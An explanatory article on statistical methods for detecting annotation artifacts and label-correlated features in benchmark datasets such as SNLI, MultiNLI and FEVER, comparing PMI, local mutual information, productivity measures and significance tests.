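# Statistical detection of label-correlated features in benchmark datasets

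## What label-correlated features are and how they enter a dataset

A benchmark dataset is a collection of examples labelled with correct answers, which researchers use to train and compare machine-learning models. A high score should indicate a skill, such as reading a sentence or recognising a bird. In many datasets, though, a model can also predict the correct answer from something that has little to do with the skill, such as a single word or the length of an answer.

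The most studied case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 pairs of English sentences introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The first sentence of each pair, the premise, is a photo caption. The second, the hypothesis, is labelled by whether it follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The three labels are about equally common, so a word unrelated to the label should appear with each about a third of the time. But *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports 52 occurrences of the capitalised word "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all of them in contradiction pairs. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports 592 occurrences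 in a larger sample, 93% of them in contradiction pairs.

In natural language inference, the correct label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. "Nobody is on the beach" contradicts a caption about surfers and follows from a caption about a deserted shore. Yet a program that answered "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contained "nobody", without reading the premise, would nearly always be right on the dataset. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) introduced the usual name for such patterns, "annotation artifacts", in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.

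### Terms

A label is the correct answer attached to an example: contradiction, waterbird, toxic, or, in the data that developers use to train chatbots, which of two responses a rater preferred. A feature is any property of an example that one can compute or name, such as the presence of a word, a length, or an image background. If the presence of a feature changes the probability of a label in the dataset, the feature is label-correlated. For a label y and a feature value a, that means

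P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a data artifact by this inequality, but the definition also includes features that belong to the task. "Animal" goes with entailment in SNLI partly because the people who wrote the hypotheses tended to generalise, but also because a dog is an animal, which a model ought to know. It is more useful to reserve the word artifact for a label-correlated feature that comes from how the dataset was made and not from the task. A core feature determines the label under the intended task. In a photograph of a bird it is the bird, and in SNLI it is the relation in meaning between the two sentences.

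The remaining two terms concern models. A model relies on a feature if its prediction changes when someone changes the feature but leaves the correct label the same. Rewriting "Nobody is on the beach" as "The beach is deserted" can test this, since the relation to the premise stays the same. A shortcut is an artifact that a trained model relies on. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) instead use "shortcut" for the model's decision rule and call the feature in the data a "shortcut opportunity", an apt phrase because a model may or may not use the feature.

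### Correlation in the data and reliance by a model

Counting examples can show whether a feature predicts the label in a dataset. One common measure is the odds ratio. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain a certain word and 60 of them are contradictions. The odds of contradiction are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Among 900 hypotheses without the word, 300 are contradictions, so the odds are 300 to 600, or 0.5. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.5, which is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

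MultiNLI (often MNLI), the successor to SNLI, contains 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). Ravuru and Srivastava put the odds ratio between "never" and contradiction in MultiNLI at 2.86. At that ratio, if a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then about 59% of the pairs with it are.

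We can't tell from the 2.86 whether a model relies on "never". Most models in this literature are fine-tuned, meaning that developers take a model already trained on a large, general body of text or images and train it further on the dataset at hand. What the model learned earlier affects which of the dataset's regularities it picks up. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, on the same MultiNLI data and found that BERT exploited contradiction cues that did not affect RoBERTa. Counting words in MultiNLI could not have predicted that difference, because the counts are the same for both models.

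In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data perfectly: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position. A convolutional network could not have done so, because its design makes it treat an object in much the same way wherever it appears. The model's design and training therefore determine which of the rules that fit the data it learns.

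### Why an ordinary test set hides the problem

Researchers usually split a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. This guards against memorisation, because the model has never seen the test examples, but not against artifacts, which are present in both parts. The star-and-moon network did well on new pictures that kept the old positions, but did no better than guessing when the positions varied.

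SNLI had more safeguards than most datasets. Each caption appears in only one of the training, development and test sets. Bowman and colleagues also had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, and 98% of those pairs received a majority label. Neither safeguard stops a word like "nobody" from predicting the label. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, artifacts are a fault in the distribution and don't make any single example wrong, so checking individual labels won't reveal them. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows that collecting more data by the same procedure shrinks the random noise around the bias but leaves the bias unchanged.

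MultiNLI includes a "mismatched" test set, whose premises come from text sources absent from the training data, according to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017). But crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both test sets in the same way, and changing the source of the premises barely affected the artifacts in the hypotheses. When Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common answer.

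A set of examples in which the feature appears without its usual label exposes a shortcut. One way to get such examples is to generate them from sentence templates, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. Half the templates for their test set, HANS, produce cases where a high overlap of words between premise and hypothesis is misleading. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains every word of "The actor danced" but does not entail it. Four models that scored well on MultiNLI's own test set mostly scored below 10% on these misleading cases, where random guessing would score 50%.

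The other way is to sort the existing test examples into groups by label and feature together, compute the accuracy within each group, and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose by combining photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with water or land backgrounds, which makes four groups. In the training set, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. An image model that the researchers fine-tuned on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

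CivilComments, also widely used in this literature, consists of 450,000 comments that crowd workers marked for toxicity and for mentions of demographic identities. A model may learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The version in *WILDS* (2020) pairs each of eight identities with each of two labels, giving 16 groups.

Low worst-group accuracy is good but indirect evidence that a model relies on the feature. It is weaker evidence than an intervention on the feature, because a group may also contain harder examples. The larger practical limitation is that researchers must identify the feature before they can form the groups, and in a new dataset the feature is usually unknown.

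### Where the features come from

Annotators' habits are the best-documented source of label-correlated features. Bowman and colleagues showed each SNLI worker a caption and asked for three new ones: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). People who do this hundreds of times settle into routines. Most captions describe an activity, and Poliak and colleagues suggest that the easiest way to contradict one is to say that the person is sleeping. Saying that nobody is there also works. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with vaguer ones, and for neutral they often added a purpose or a cause.

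Some of these routines may come from the instructions given to the writers. Their worked example used a caption about two dogs running through a field. It gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true alternative and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the possible one. "Outdoors" and "animal" became two of the words most typical of entailment. About 2,500 people wrote hypotheses for SNLI, all working from the same instructions. Gardner and colleagues argue that averaging over many people removes only the habits they do not share.

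Expert writers have the same problem. The Winograd Schema Challenge was a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. According to *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), its writers repeated their own problem-making strategies without noticing. The paper introduced a successor dataset, also called WinoGrande, with about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank problems of the same type. In one example, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the solver must decide which of them had less time to get ready for school. Crowd workers wrote the problems, and the team ran a filtering algorithm over the results rather than rely on the workers' care alone. Developers still use WinoGrande to evaluate new language models, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

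Other features come with the source material and appear even when annotators do nothing odd. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow". People who write "amazing" in a film review mostly liked the film. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

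Artifacts are hardest to distinguish from core features in data such as reviews. For a company that wants to sort its reviews, "amazing" is a useful clue. Gardner and colleagues, who want to test whether a machine understands language, hold that no single word should indicate the label. Whether "amazing" counts as an artifact therefore depends on what the reviews are used for, which can't be determined statistically.

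The newest source of label-correlated features is text-generating models, which now write many examples that people used to write. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and a third of the original training captions. The give-away words in the resulting hypotheses came from a smaller set than those in the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 45,000 contradictions. An earlier version of the work, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), traced many of the give-away words to the prompt, much as the human writers' routines seem to come from the worked example.

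Those three models are old, but datasets from the same period are still in use. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover* that the made-up answers in HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot them, average 11.2 words, while the correct answers average 2.3. Text labelled "human-written" may also come from a model. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate that 33–46% of the crowd workers on one summarisation job probably had a language model do the writing.

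### What each kind of detector needs

The most useful way to group methods for finding label-correlated features is by what they require. Some need only the data. Others need a record of the training run, known as training dynamics, which contains the model's prediction on each training example, logged repeatedly during training. A third group trains a second model that is deliberately weak or narrow, such as one that sees only the hypothesis, not the premise. The last group starts from a trained model and an embedding of its inputs, which represents each input as a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar numbers.

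| What one needs | What the method does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Only the data | Counts how often features and labels occur together, or fits a simple classifier to surface features | Named features, with a strength of association |
| One training run | Tracks how soon and how steadily the model gets each example right | A score for every training example |
| A second, weaker model | Checks which examples the weak model can already solve | Examples that a shortcut may be enough to solve |
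| A trained model and an embedding | Clusters the examples that the model gets wrong | Groups of similar errors, without names |

Data-only methods need little computation and work on a test set that has no accompanying training data, which is why Namjoo and colleagues prefer one for auditing finished benchmarks. However, they find only patterns that somebody thought to count. The other three can find patterns that nobody had in mind, but they return examples, and a person must work out what the examples have in common. Ravuru and Srivastava criticize clustering for this, since its output is a set of numbered groups. These three methods also bear more directly on whether a model relies on a pattern, because they use a model in the search, although it is often not the model whose score is in doubt.

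The borders between these categories are not sharp. Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered WinoGrande by computing embeddings with a fine-tuned language model, then training dozens of simple classifiers on them to find the problems that were too easy to predict.

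## Counting how often words and labels occur together

The simplest way to look for label-correlated features is to count how often each word in a dataset occurs with each label and see which counts are lopsided. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l)) ]

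Here p(w, l) is the share of examples that contain the word w and have the label l, p(w) is the share that contain the word, and p(l) is the share that have the label. PMI is zero when the word and the label occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive when they occur together more often. With base-2 logarithms, PMI is measured in bits, and a value of one bit means they occur together twice as often as they would by chance.

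### Running the scan

The first step is tokenization, which means splitting the text into the units to count. Small choices in this step change the results. Proebsting and Poliak kept capital letters, so "tv" and "TV" appear separately in their list of ten contradiction words for SNLI, which also includes "television". *No More Distractions* (Chen, 2024) lists "cat" among the most skewed words in SNLI, but one of its examples for that word contains "catch" instead, in a sentence about a football player jumping for a ball. Removing very common words before counting is also risky, because standard lists of such words tend to include "no" and "not", which are among the strongest cues.

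The next step is to fill in a table with counts, using a row for each word and a column for each label. Many researchers then add a constant to every cell, which is called smoothing. They turn the counts into probabilities, compute the PMI for each word and label, and sort each label's words by PMI.

The last step is to read the top entries in each list, look at the examples that contain them, and ask where the pattern came from. The lists are often repetitive. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) scanned a dataset of causal-reasoning problems for sequences of up to four tokens. The top four were "a cause", "a cause for", "A causes" and "A causes something", which probably reflect only one or two habits of phrasing.

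### The word lists for SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues ran this scan on the training sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, adding 100 to the raw counts. These are some of the words that came out on top:

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | some, yes, something, sometimes, various |
| Neutral | tall, first, sad, favorite | because, popular, many, most |
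| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat | never, no, nothing |

The most common of these words is "outside", which appears in 8.0% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses. "Sleeping" appears in 3.2% of SNLI contradictions and "cat" in 1.3%. Plain negation is more common in MultiNLI, where 7.6% of contradictions contain "no" and 5.0% contain "never". "Because" appears in 4.1% of MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses.

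Gururangan and colleagues used the lists to infer how the crowd workers wrote. Besides swapping specific words for general ones, workers seem to have replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least" and left out people's gender. For neutral hypotheses, they added details that the caption leaves open, such as that a man is tall or sad. "Naked", further down the list, contradicts any description of clothing, and "cat" is probably there because so many of the photos show dogs. These explanations are plausible, but they are conjecture based on word lists rather than the workers' own accounts. Even the top words are fairly rare, so Gururangan and colleagues concluded that workers used many different routines.

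Poliak and colleagues counted the hypotheses that contain at least one word whose p(l|w) exceeds a threshold, where p(l|w) is the share of word w's occurrences that have label l. They plotted this count against the threshold. For SNLI, the count falls gradually as the threshold rises from one third. For DPR, a two-label dataset about what pronouns refer to, it drops sharply just above one half, because few words in DPR occur much more often with one label than with the other.

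### Why a word seen once ranks first

Dividing p(w, l) by p(w) gives p(l|w), so the formula can also be written as

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(l|w) / p(l) ].

The word's frequency cancels out of PMI. Gardner and colleagues point out that when the labels are balanced, p(l) is the same for every label, so ranking by PMI is the same as ranking by p(l|w).

Suppose a dataset has 550,000 hypotheses, about as many as SNLI's training set, and three equally common labels. A one-off word occurs once, in a contradiction. A skewed word occurs in 200 hypotheses, 198 of them contradictions. A common word occurs in 60,000, of which 36% are contradictions. Their PMI with contradiction is

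- one-off word: log₂(1.00 × 3) = 1.58 bits
- skewed word: log₂(0.99 × 3) = 1.57 bits
- common word: log₂(0.36 × 3) = 0.11 bits

The word that occurs only once, which could be a typing error, ranks first. Its single occurrence is enough to give it 1.58 bits, the highest score possible in this dataset.

The other two have close counterparts in SNLI. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, scanned the SNLI training set for bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. "Nobody has" occurs 340 times, always in contradictions. "Man is" occurs 56,721 times, 36% of them in contradictions.

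The common word has a PMI of only 0.11, but it appears in 21,600 contradictions, 1,600 more than an even split would give. The excess for the skewed word is only about 131. The skewed word matters more for finding words that predict the label, but the common word may matter more for measuring how far the whole dataset departs from balance.

PMI scores for different labels are also not comparable when the labels are unbalanced. A word that appears only with a label found on 10% of examples scores 3.3 bits, while a word that appears only with a label found on 90% scores 0.15 bits.

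### Repairs

Researchers have several ways to stop rare words from crowding out the rest. Applied to the three words, they give quite different rankings:

| Measure | One-off word (1 of 1) | Skewed word (198 of 200) | Common word (21,600 of 60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI, in bits | 1.58 | 1.57 | 0.11 |
| PMI after adding 100 to each count | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Normalized PMI | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
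| Local mutual information, in millionths of a bit | 3 | 565 | 4,360 |
| Log-frequency version, with natural logarithms | 0 | 5.76 | 0.77 |

Poliak and colleagues dropped words that occur fewer than five times and ranked the rest by overall frequency. This removes words that occur only once, but other chance associations remain. If a word has no connection to three balanced labels and occurs five times, there is a 1 in 81 chance that all five occurrences have the same label, and a large vocabulary contains many such words. Their list of entailment words includes "opposing" based on exactly five occurrences.

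Proebsting and Poliak required p(l|w) to be at least 0.8 and again ranked the words by frequency. In their sample of the human-written SNLI, the most frequent entailment word to meet this threshold was "Humans", with 128 occurrences. In the version written by Mistral 7B, it was "There", with 16,707 occurrences, 99% of them in entailed hypotheses. The 0.8 threshold works well for finding blatant cues like these, but it would discard the common word in the example. Gardner and colleagues consider such cut-offs arbitrary and use a significance test that accounts for both frequency and skew.

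**Smoothing.** Adding 100 to each word's count with each label changes the one-off word's share of contradictions from 1/1 to 101/301, almost a third. The skewed word's share drops to 298/500, and the common word's share hardly changes. The size of the constant matters a good deal, since adding 1 instead of 100 still gives the one-off word a score of 0.58 bits, well above the common word's.

**Normalized PMI** divides PMI by −log p(w, l), the highest value PMI could take for a pair that occurs together that often, so it ranges from −1 to 1. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which introduced a fact-checking dataset, monitored normalized PMI throughout annotation and found no strong link between the words in a claim and the verdict. The formula works for any countable feature, and *FEVEROUS* also found a value of 0.14 between a "supported" verdict and evidence that comes first on its page.

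However, a low value isn't reassuring on its own. The skewed word gets only 0.14, even though it predicts the label 99% of the time. A classifier given only the claims provides better evidence in the dataset's favor. Its accuracy was 58%, compared with 56% for always giving the most common verdict.

**Local mutual information.** Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, wanted a measure that would find cues that are both frequent and skewed. They took one from earlier work on word co-occurrence that multiplies PMI by the joint frequency:

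LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log [ p(l|w) / p(l) ]

Schuster and colleagues applied this measure to the bigrams in FEVER, a dataset in which a system must decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. The top bigram for the "refutes" label in the training set was "did not", with 83% of its occurrences in refuted claims. Eight others in the top ten express or imply a negative, including "yet to", "failed to" and "unable to". Schuster and colleagues attribute this to the way annotators altered true claims to make false ones. The remaining bigram, "to be", is much less skewed, at 50%, and ranks in the top ten partly because it is common.

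The same scan can also compare datasets. *Fool Me Twice* (2021), whose claims come from players of a game, ran it separately on the training and development sets as a simple check against chance patterns. In FEVER, "did not" and "is only" were strong cues in both sets, while no bigram in the game's claims was a strong cue in both. In *FaVIQ* (2021), which builds claims from information-seeking questions, most of the top bigrams were the same for supported and refuted claims.

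Weighting by frequency can favor common words too much. In the three-word example it puts the common word first by a wide margin, and Román Jaimes found the same problem in SNLI. The top bigram for contradiction was "in the", which occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions. "Nobody is" ranked sixth, although all 1,784 of its occurrences are in contradictions. Replacing the joint frequency with the logarithm of the joint count moved "nobody is" to first place. Every bigram in the new top 15 had a p(l|w) of at least 0.83, and five of them were explicit negations, up from one.

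Román Jaimes calls "in the" uninformative, which was true for that project, because it aimed to pick out hypotheses with a strong cue and have a language model rewrite their premises so that the label changed. But 42% of the hypotheses containing "in the" are contradictions, roughly 2,900 more than an even split would give, while the excess for "nobody is" is about 1,200. Gardner and colleagues take small skews in frequent words seriously, and a scan that gives less weight to frequency will rank those words too low to be noticed.

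### Productivity and coverage

In some datasets the model chooses between two answers, so a word is a useful cue only if it appears in just one of them. Niven and Kao (2019) devised measures for this situation in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Each item in their dataset gives a claim, a reason, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is that all other search engines do.

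For a cue k in a dataset of n items, Niven and Kao define:

- applicability, α: the number of items in which k appears in one warrant but not the other
- productivity, π: the share of those items in which the warrant with k is the correct one
- coverage, ξ = α/n: the share of all items in which the cue is applicable

A cue helps if its productivity is above 1/m, where m is the number of options. The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64 over the whole dataset. In the 1,210 training items, its productivity was 0.65 and its coverage was 0.66. So "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants in about 800 training items, and picking that warrant would have been right in about 520 of them.

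The two numbers together show how useful a cue is. A program that picks the warrant with "not" whenever it can, and guesses otherwise, would be right 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57% of the time over the whole dataset. In the test set, where productivity is 0.52, it would be right about 52% of the time. "Not" alone therefore can't explain why BERT's best run scored 77% on that test set. Niven and Kao attribute the score to many cues combined, including "is", "do", "are" and bigrams such as "will not". The gap between training and test figures is a reason to compute these measures separately for each part of a dataset.

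### What word counts miss

A scan of single words can't detect cues that exist only in combination. Suppose "all" and "not" each occur equally often with true and false statements, but a statement is true if it contains exactly one of them and false otherwise. Each word has a PMI of zero, but the two together determine the label. Bigrams help only when the words are adjacent. Counting every pair is hard because the roughly 28,000 distinct words that Gardner and colleagues counted in SNLI make about 392 million pairs, most of them too rare to judge. Ravuru and Srivastava avoid counting every pair by having a language model propose features, which can be any pattern that a line of code can check.

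A list of words also doesn't show whether length correlates with the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral. Once someone thinks to test length, they can easily group hypotheses into length bands and apply the same formulas.

Relations between two texts are harder to detect by counting words, because they depend on the premise as well as the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. With balanced labels, a hypothesis of this kind is entailed about 96% of the time, so complete overlap is nearly as strong a cue as the word "nobody".

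High overlap between paired sentences can make a dataset look less biased in a word scan than it is. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared ways of collecting data, using about 3,000 examples from each to keep the PMI lists comparable. Two methods that start from pairs of similar sentences produced data with weaker links between words and labels. The paper warns that this might be a side effect of the high overlap between the sentences, which is itself a known artifact.

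Poliak and colleagues found that grammaticality, which nobody had thought to count, was a cue to the label in FN+, a dataset whose hypotheses were sentences with one word swapped for a supposed paraphrase. FN+ had few frequent give-away words, but a classifier that saw only the hypotheses still got 61.1% right, against 57.5% for always choosing the more common label. Bad swaps had produced hypotheses such as "That is the way the system creations", which were usually not entailed. The team checked 100 hypotheses that the classifier had labelled correctly, half of them entailed and half not. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others.

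The counts also don't show whether a word is an artifact or a core feature. Another dataset in the same study includes questions about whether a participant in an event was sentient. Without seeing the premise, the classifier correctly guessed that "experts" were sentient and "the campaign" was not. The word "experts" predicts the label because experts are sentient, and Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different category of bias from a worker's habit.

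*FiLoRA* (2026) found the same problem in datasets that combine several kinds of input, such as MM-IMDb, which pairs film posters with plot summaries. It ranked groups of features by mutual information, the average of PMI over all combinations of feature and label. Several of the groups most strongly linked to the label consisted mainly of spurious features, so the ranking could not separate spurious features from those relevant to the task.

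## A significance test for single features

Several of the repairs to PMI require choosing a cut-off or constant. A significance test replaces these choices with an estimate of how often chance alone would produce counts as lopsided as those observed if the word had no connection to the label. This requires first deciding what the counts should look like in an unbiased dataset. Gardner and colleagues offer both such a standard and a test.

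### Competency problems

The test's standard is the competency problem, a task in which no single feature by itself carries information about the label. For every feature x, p(y | x) is then 0.5 with two labels and 1/3 with SNLI's three. The features together may still determine the label completely.

The standard rests on the view that a sentence's meaning comes from combining many parts, each of which gives little information about the whole. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" also appears in negated, sarcastic and metaphorical sentences, and would not judge a film review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues therefore attribute the word's correlation with positive reviews to how often reviewers use words in certain ways, and argue that a model that learns this correlation has not learned how words combine. They conclude that all correlations between simple features and labels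 in language-understanding tasks are spurious.

This claim is strong, and it is convenient because nobody has to decide word by word which correlations are legitimate. It leaves open what counts as a simple feature. Gardner and colleagues mostly use single words and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### How biased collection shifts the proportions

To connect the standard to real data, Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer who draws an example from an unbiased pool. If the example pairs the feature with the label the writer is biased against, such as "amazing" in a negative review, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again.

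Suppose the pool supplies 200 reviews that contain "amazing", 100 positive and 100 negative. The writer keeps all the positive ones and 100(1 − r) of the negative ones, so the positive share becomes

p = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

Gardner and colleagues reach the same result with a longer derivation that accounts for the redrawing. If f is the share of examples in the pool that contain the feature, the feature and the positive label occur together in the finished dataset with probability f/(2 − fr), and the feature occurs with probability (2f − fr)/(2 − fr). Dividing the first by the second cancels f and gives p = 1/(2 − r). When r is 0, p is 0.5. It rises to 0.526 at r = 0.1, to 0.667 at r = 0.5, and to 1 at r = 1, when the writer rejects every negative example.

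The same counting works for three labels. If the writer rejects an example with probability r whenever it has one of the other two labels, then p = 1/(3 − 2r). A word with 36% of its occurrences in contradictions corresponds to a rejection rate of about 11%, and a word with 99% of its occurrences there corresponds to a rate of 99.5%.

Gardner and colleagues defend rejection as a first approximation of how human bias affects the finished data. Nobody wrote SNLI this way, and they do not claim that rejection describes how writers think.

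The observed share will differ somewhat from p because the dataset is finite. If occurrences are independent, each one has the label with probability p, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the observed share over n occurrences is therefore

p(1 − p)/n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n).

Gardner and colleagues' printed variance formula squares the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², which seems to be a mistake. At r = 0 it gives 1/(16n), but the proportion of heads in n fair coin flips has variance 1/(4n). This doesn't affect their test, which uses the standard formula.

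### The test

The null hypothesis is that r = 0, so that the word occurs with the label at the expected rate p₀. The z-statistic measures how far the observed share p̂ lies above that rate, in standard errors:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here are the three words from the PMI example, with p₀ = 1/3:

| Word | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI, in bits | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 1 | 100% | 1.58 | 1.4 |
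| Skewed | 200 | 99% | 1.57 | 19.7 |
| Common | 60,000 | 36% | 0.11 | 13.9 |

Because z multiplies the deviation by the square root of n, the one-off word falls from first place to last, and the common word, which PMI scored far below the others, comes close to the skewed one. Local mutual information gives frequency more weight than z does, and its logarithmic version gives it less.

Testing a large vocabulary requires a strict threshold. If none of SNLI's 28,000 words were associated with the contradiction label, a test at the 0.01 level would still flag about 280 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.01/28,000, or about 1 in 2.8 million, and raises the threshold for z from 2.33 to about 4.96. The chance of even one false alarm for a given label is then at most 1%. Testing every word against all three labels takes 84,000 tests, but correcting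 for all of them would raise the threshold only to about 5.17.

The correction matters even when there are few tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair, which takes six tests. At the 0.05 level, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference in 19.2% of runs, compared with 4.2% for Bonferroni-corrected tests. When the features are words, the correction can change the conclusion about a dataset. In *Possible Stories* (2022), a reading-comprehension dataset, 12 tokens were linked to the correct answer at the uncorrected 0.01 level, but none were after correcting for vocabulary size.

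Solving the formula for p̂ gives the share of a word's occurrences that must have the same label for the test to flag it. With three labels and a threshold of 4.96, that share is 86% for a word that occurs 20 times, 50% at 200 occurrences, and 35% at 20,000. On a plot of share against frequency, the threshold is therefore a falling curve, whereas a PMI cut-off is a horizontal line.

The formula becomes unreliable for rare words because it approximates a count with a normal distribution. By the formula, a word could cross the threshold with 13 occurrences, all with one label. The exact probability of that is (1/3)¹³, about 1 in 1.6 million, which is still too high, so the word would need 14 occurrences.

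When the labels are unbalanced, p₀ should be the label's overall share in the dataset. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) used this value for a test set of about 5,000 commonsense statements, of which roughly 22% are plausible. With p₀ = 0.5, a word with 100 occurrences, 78 of them in implausible statements, would have had a z of 5.6 and crossed the paper's threshold, even though its split between labels matches that of the whole dataset.

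### Why larger datasets have more flagged words

For a fixed bias, z grows with the square root of the number of occurrences. With two labels and r = 0.1, p is 0.526. If the word appears in 1% of examples, a dataset of 10,000 examples contains it 100 times, and the expected z is 0.5. The expected z is 1.7 in a dataset of 100,000 and 5.3 in a dataset of a million. It reaches the threshold of 4.96 at about 8,900 occurrences. At that count, the test detects the word only about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below p as above it. Detecting it 90% of the time takes about 14,000 occurrences.

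Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI. They drew a random sample of 24% of the training data to compare with an equal number of examples that a model had found ambiguous. The random sample had far fewer flagged words than the full training set. They take this as support for their result that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts, and write that datasets will "increasingly deviate" from competency problems as they grow.

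That wording is easy to misread, because p stays at 1/(2 − r) whatever the size of the dataset. A larger dataset only gives the test more power to detect the deviation. A small dataset with no flagged words may be just as biased as a large one with hundreds, so comparing the number of flagged words in datasets of different sizes is of little use unless the larger one is first subsampled to the same size.

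### Significance and effect size

Linguists had met this problem before. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argued that people choose words for a purpose, so the null hypothesis of no association is never exactly true, and a test will always reject it given enough text. A test can separate random associations from non-random ones, but it can't show whether an association has a reason behind it or is arbitrary, which is what linguists usually want to know.

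Kilgarriff demonstrated the point with 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, which he split randomly into two halves. There was no meaningful difference between the halves, so a measure of how much each word's frequency differed between them should have averaged 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 even for the rarest group of words.

Part of the cause is that words come in clusters. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, give the example of the name "Matilda" in British fiction, which occurs 408 times in books by men and 169 times in books by women. A test that treats every word as an independent draw puts the probability of such a difference at less than 1 in 10,000. But the name appears in only five of the 409 books, and all 408 occurrences in books by men come from one novel. Tests that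 account for how the name is spread over the books give probabilities from 0.19 to 0.78. Lijffijt and colleagues conclude that significance tests remain useful if the unit is the text rather than the word.

The z-test for label-correlated features also treats occurrences as independent. SNLI's roughly 2,500 writers produced more than 200 hypotheses each on average, so a few people could be responsible for a moderately rare word's skew. Gardner and colleagues also counted a word twice if it appeared twice in one example, although both occurrences must have the same label. Nobody seems to have measured how much this dependence between occurrences inflates z in SNLI. For benchmark scores, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* found in simulations that accounting for clusters of related questions made standard errors about 1.4 to 2.1 times as large.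 If the same held for words, "common" in the example above would still pass the test easily, with a z of at least 6.6, but a word with a z of 8 might not.

Even a correct z is a poor measure of how useful a word is as a cue. The common word has a z of 13.9, but a program that answered "contradiction" whenever it saw the word would be right 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. The same rule would be right 99% of the time for the skewed word, though its z is not much higher. It is better to report the share alongside z, with a confidence interval. At the 95% level, the interval runs from 35.6% to 36.4% for the common word, and from about 96% to nearly 100% for the skewed one. According to Lijffijt and colleagues, the linguist Stefan Gries proposed roughly this remedy in reply to Kilgarriff.

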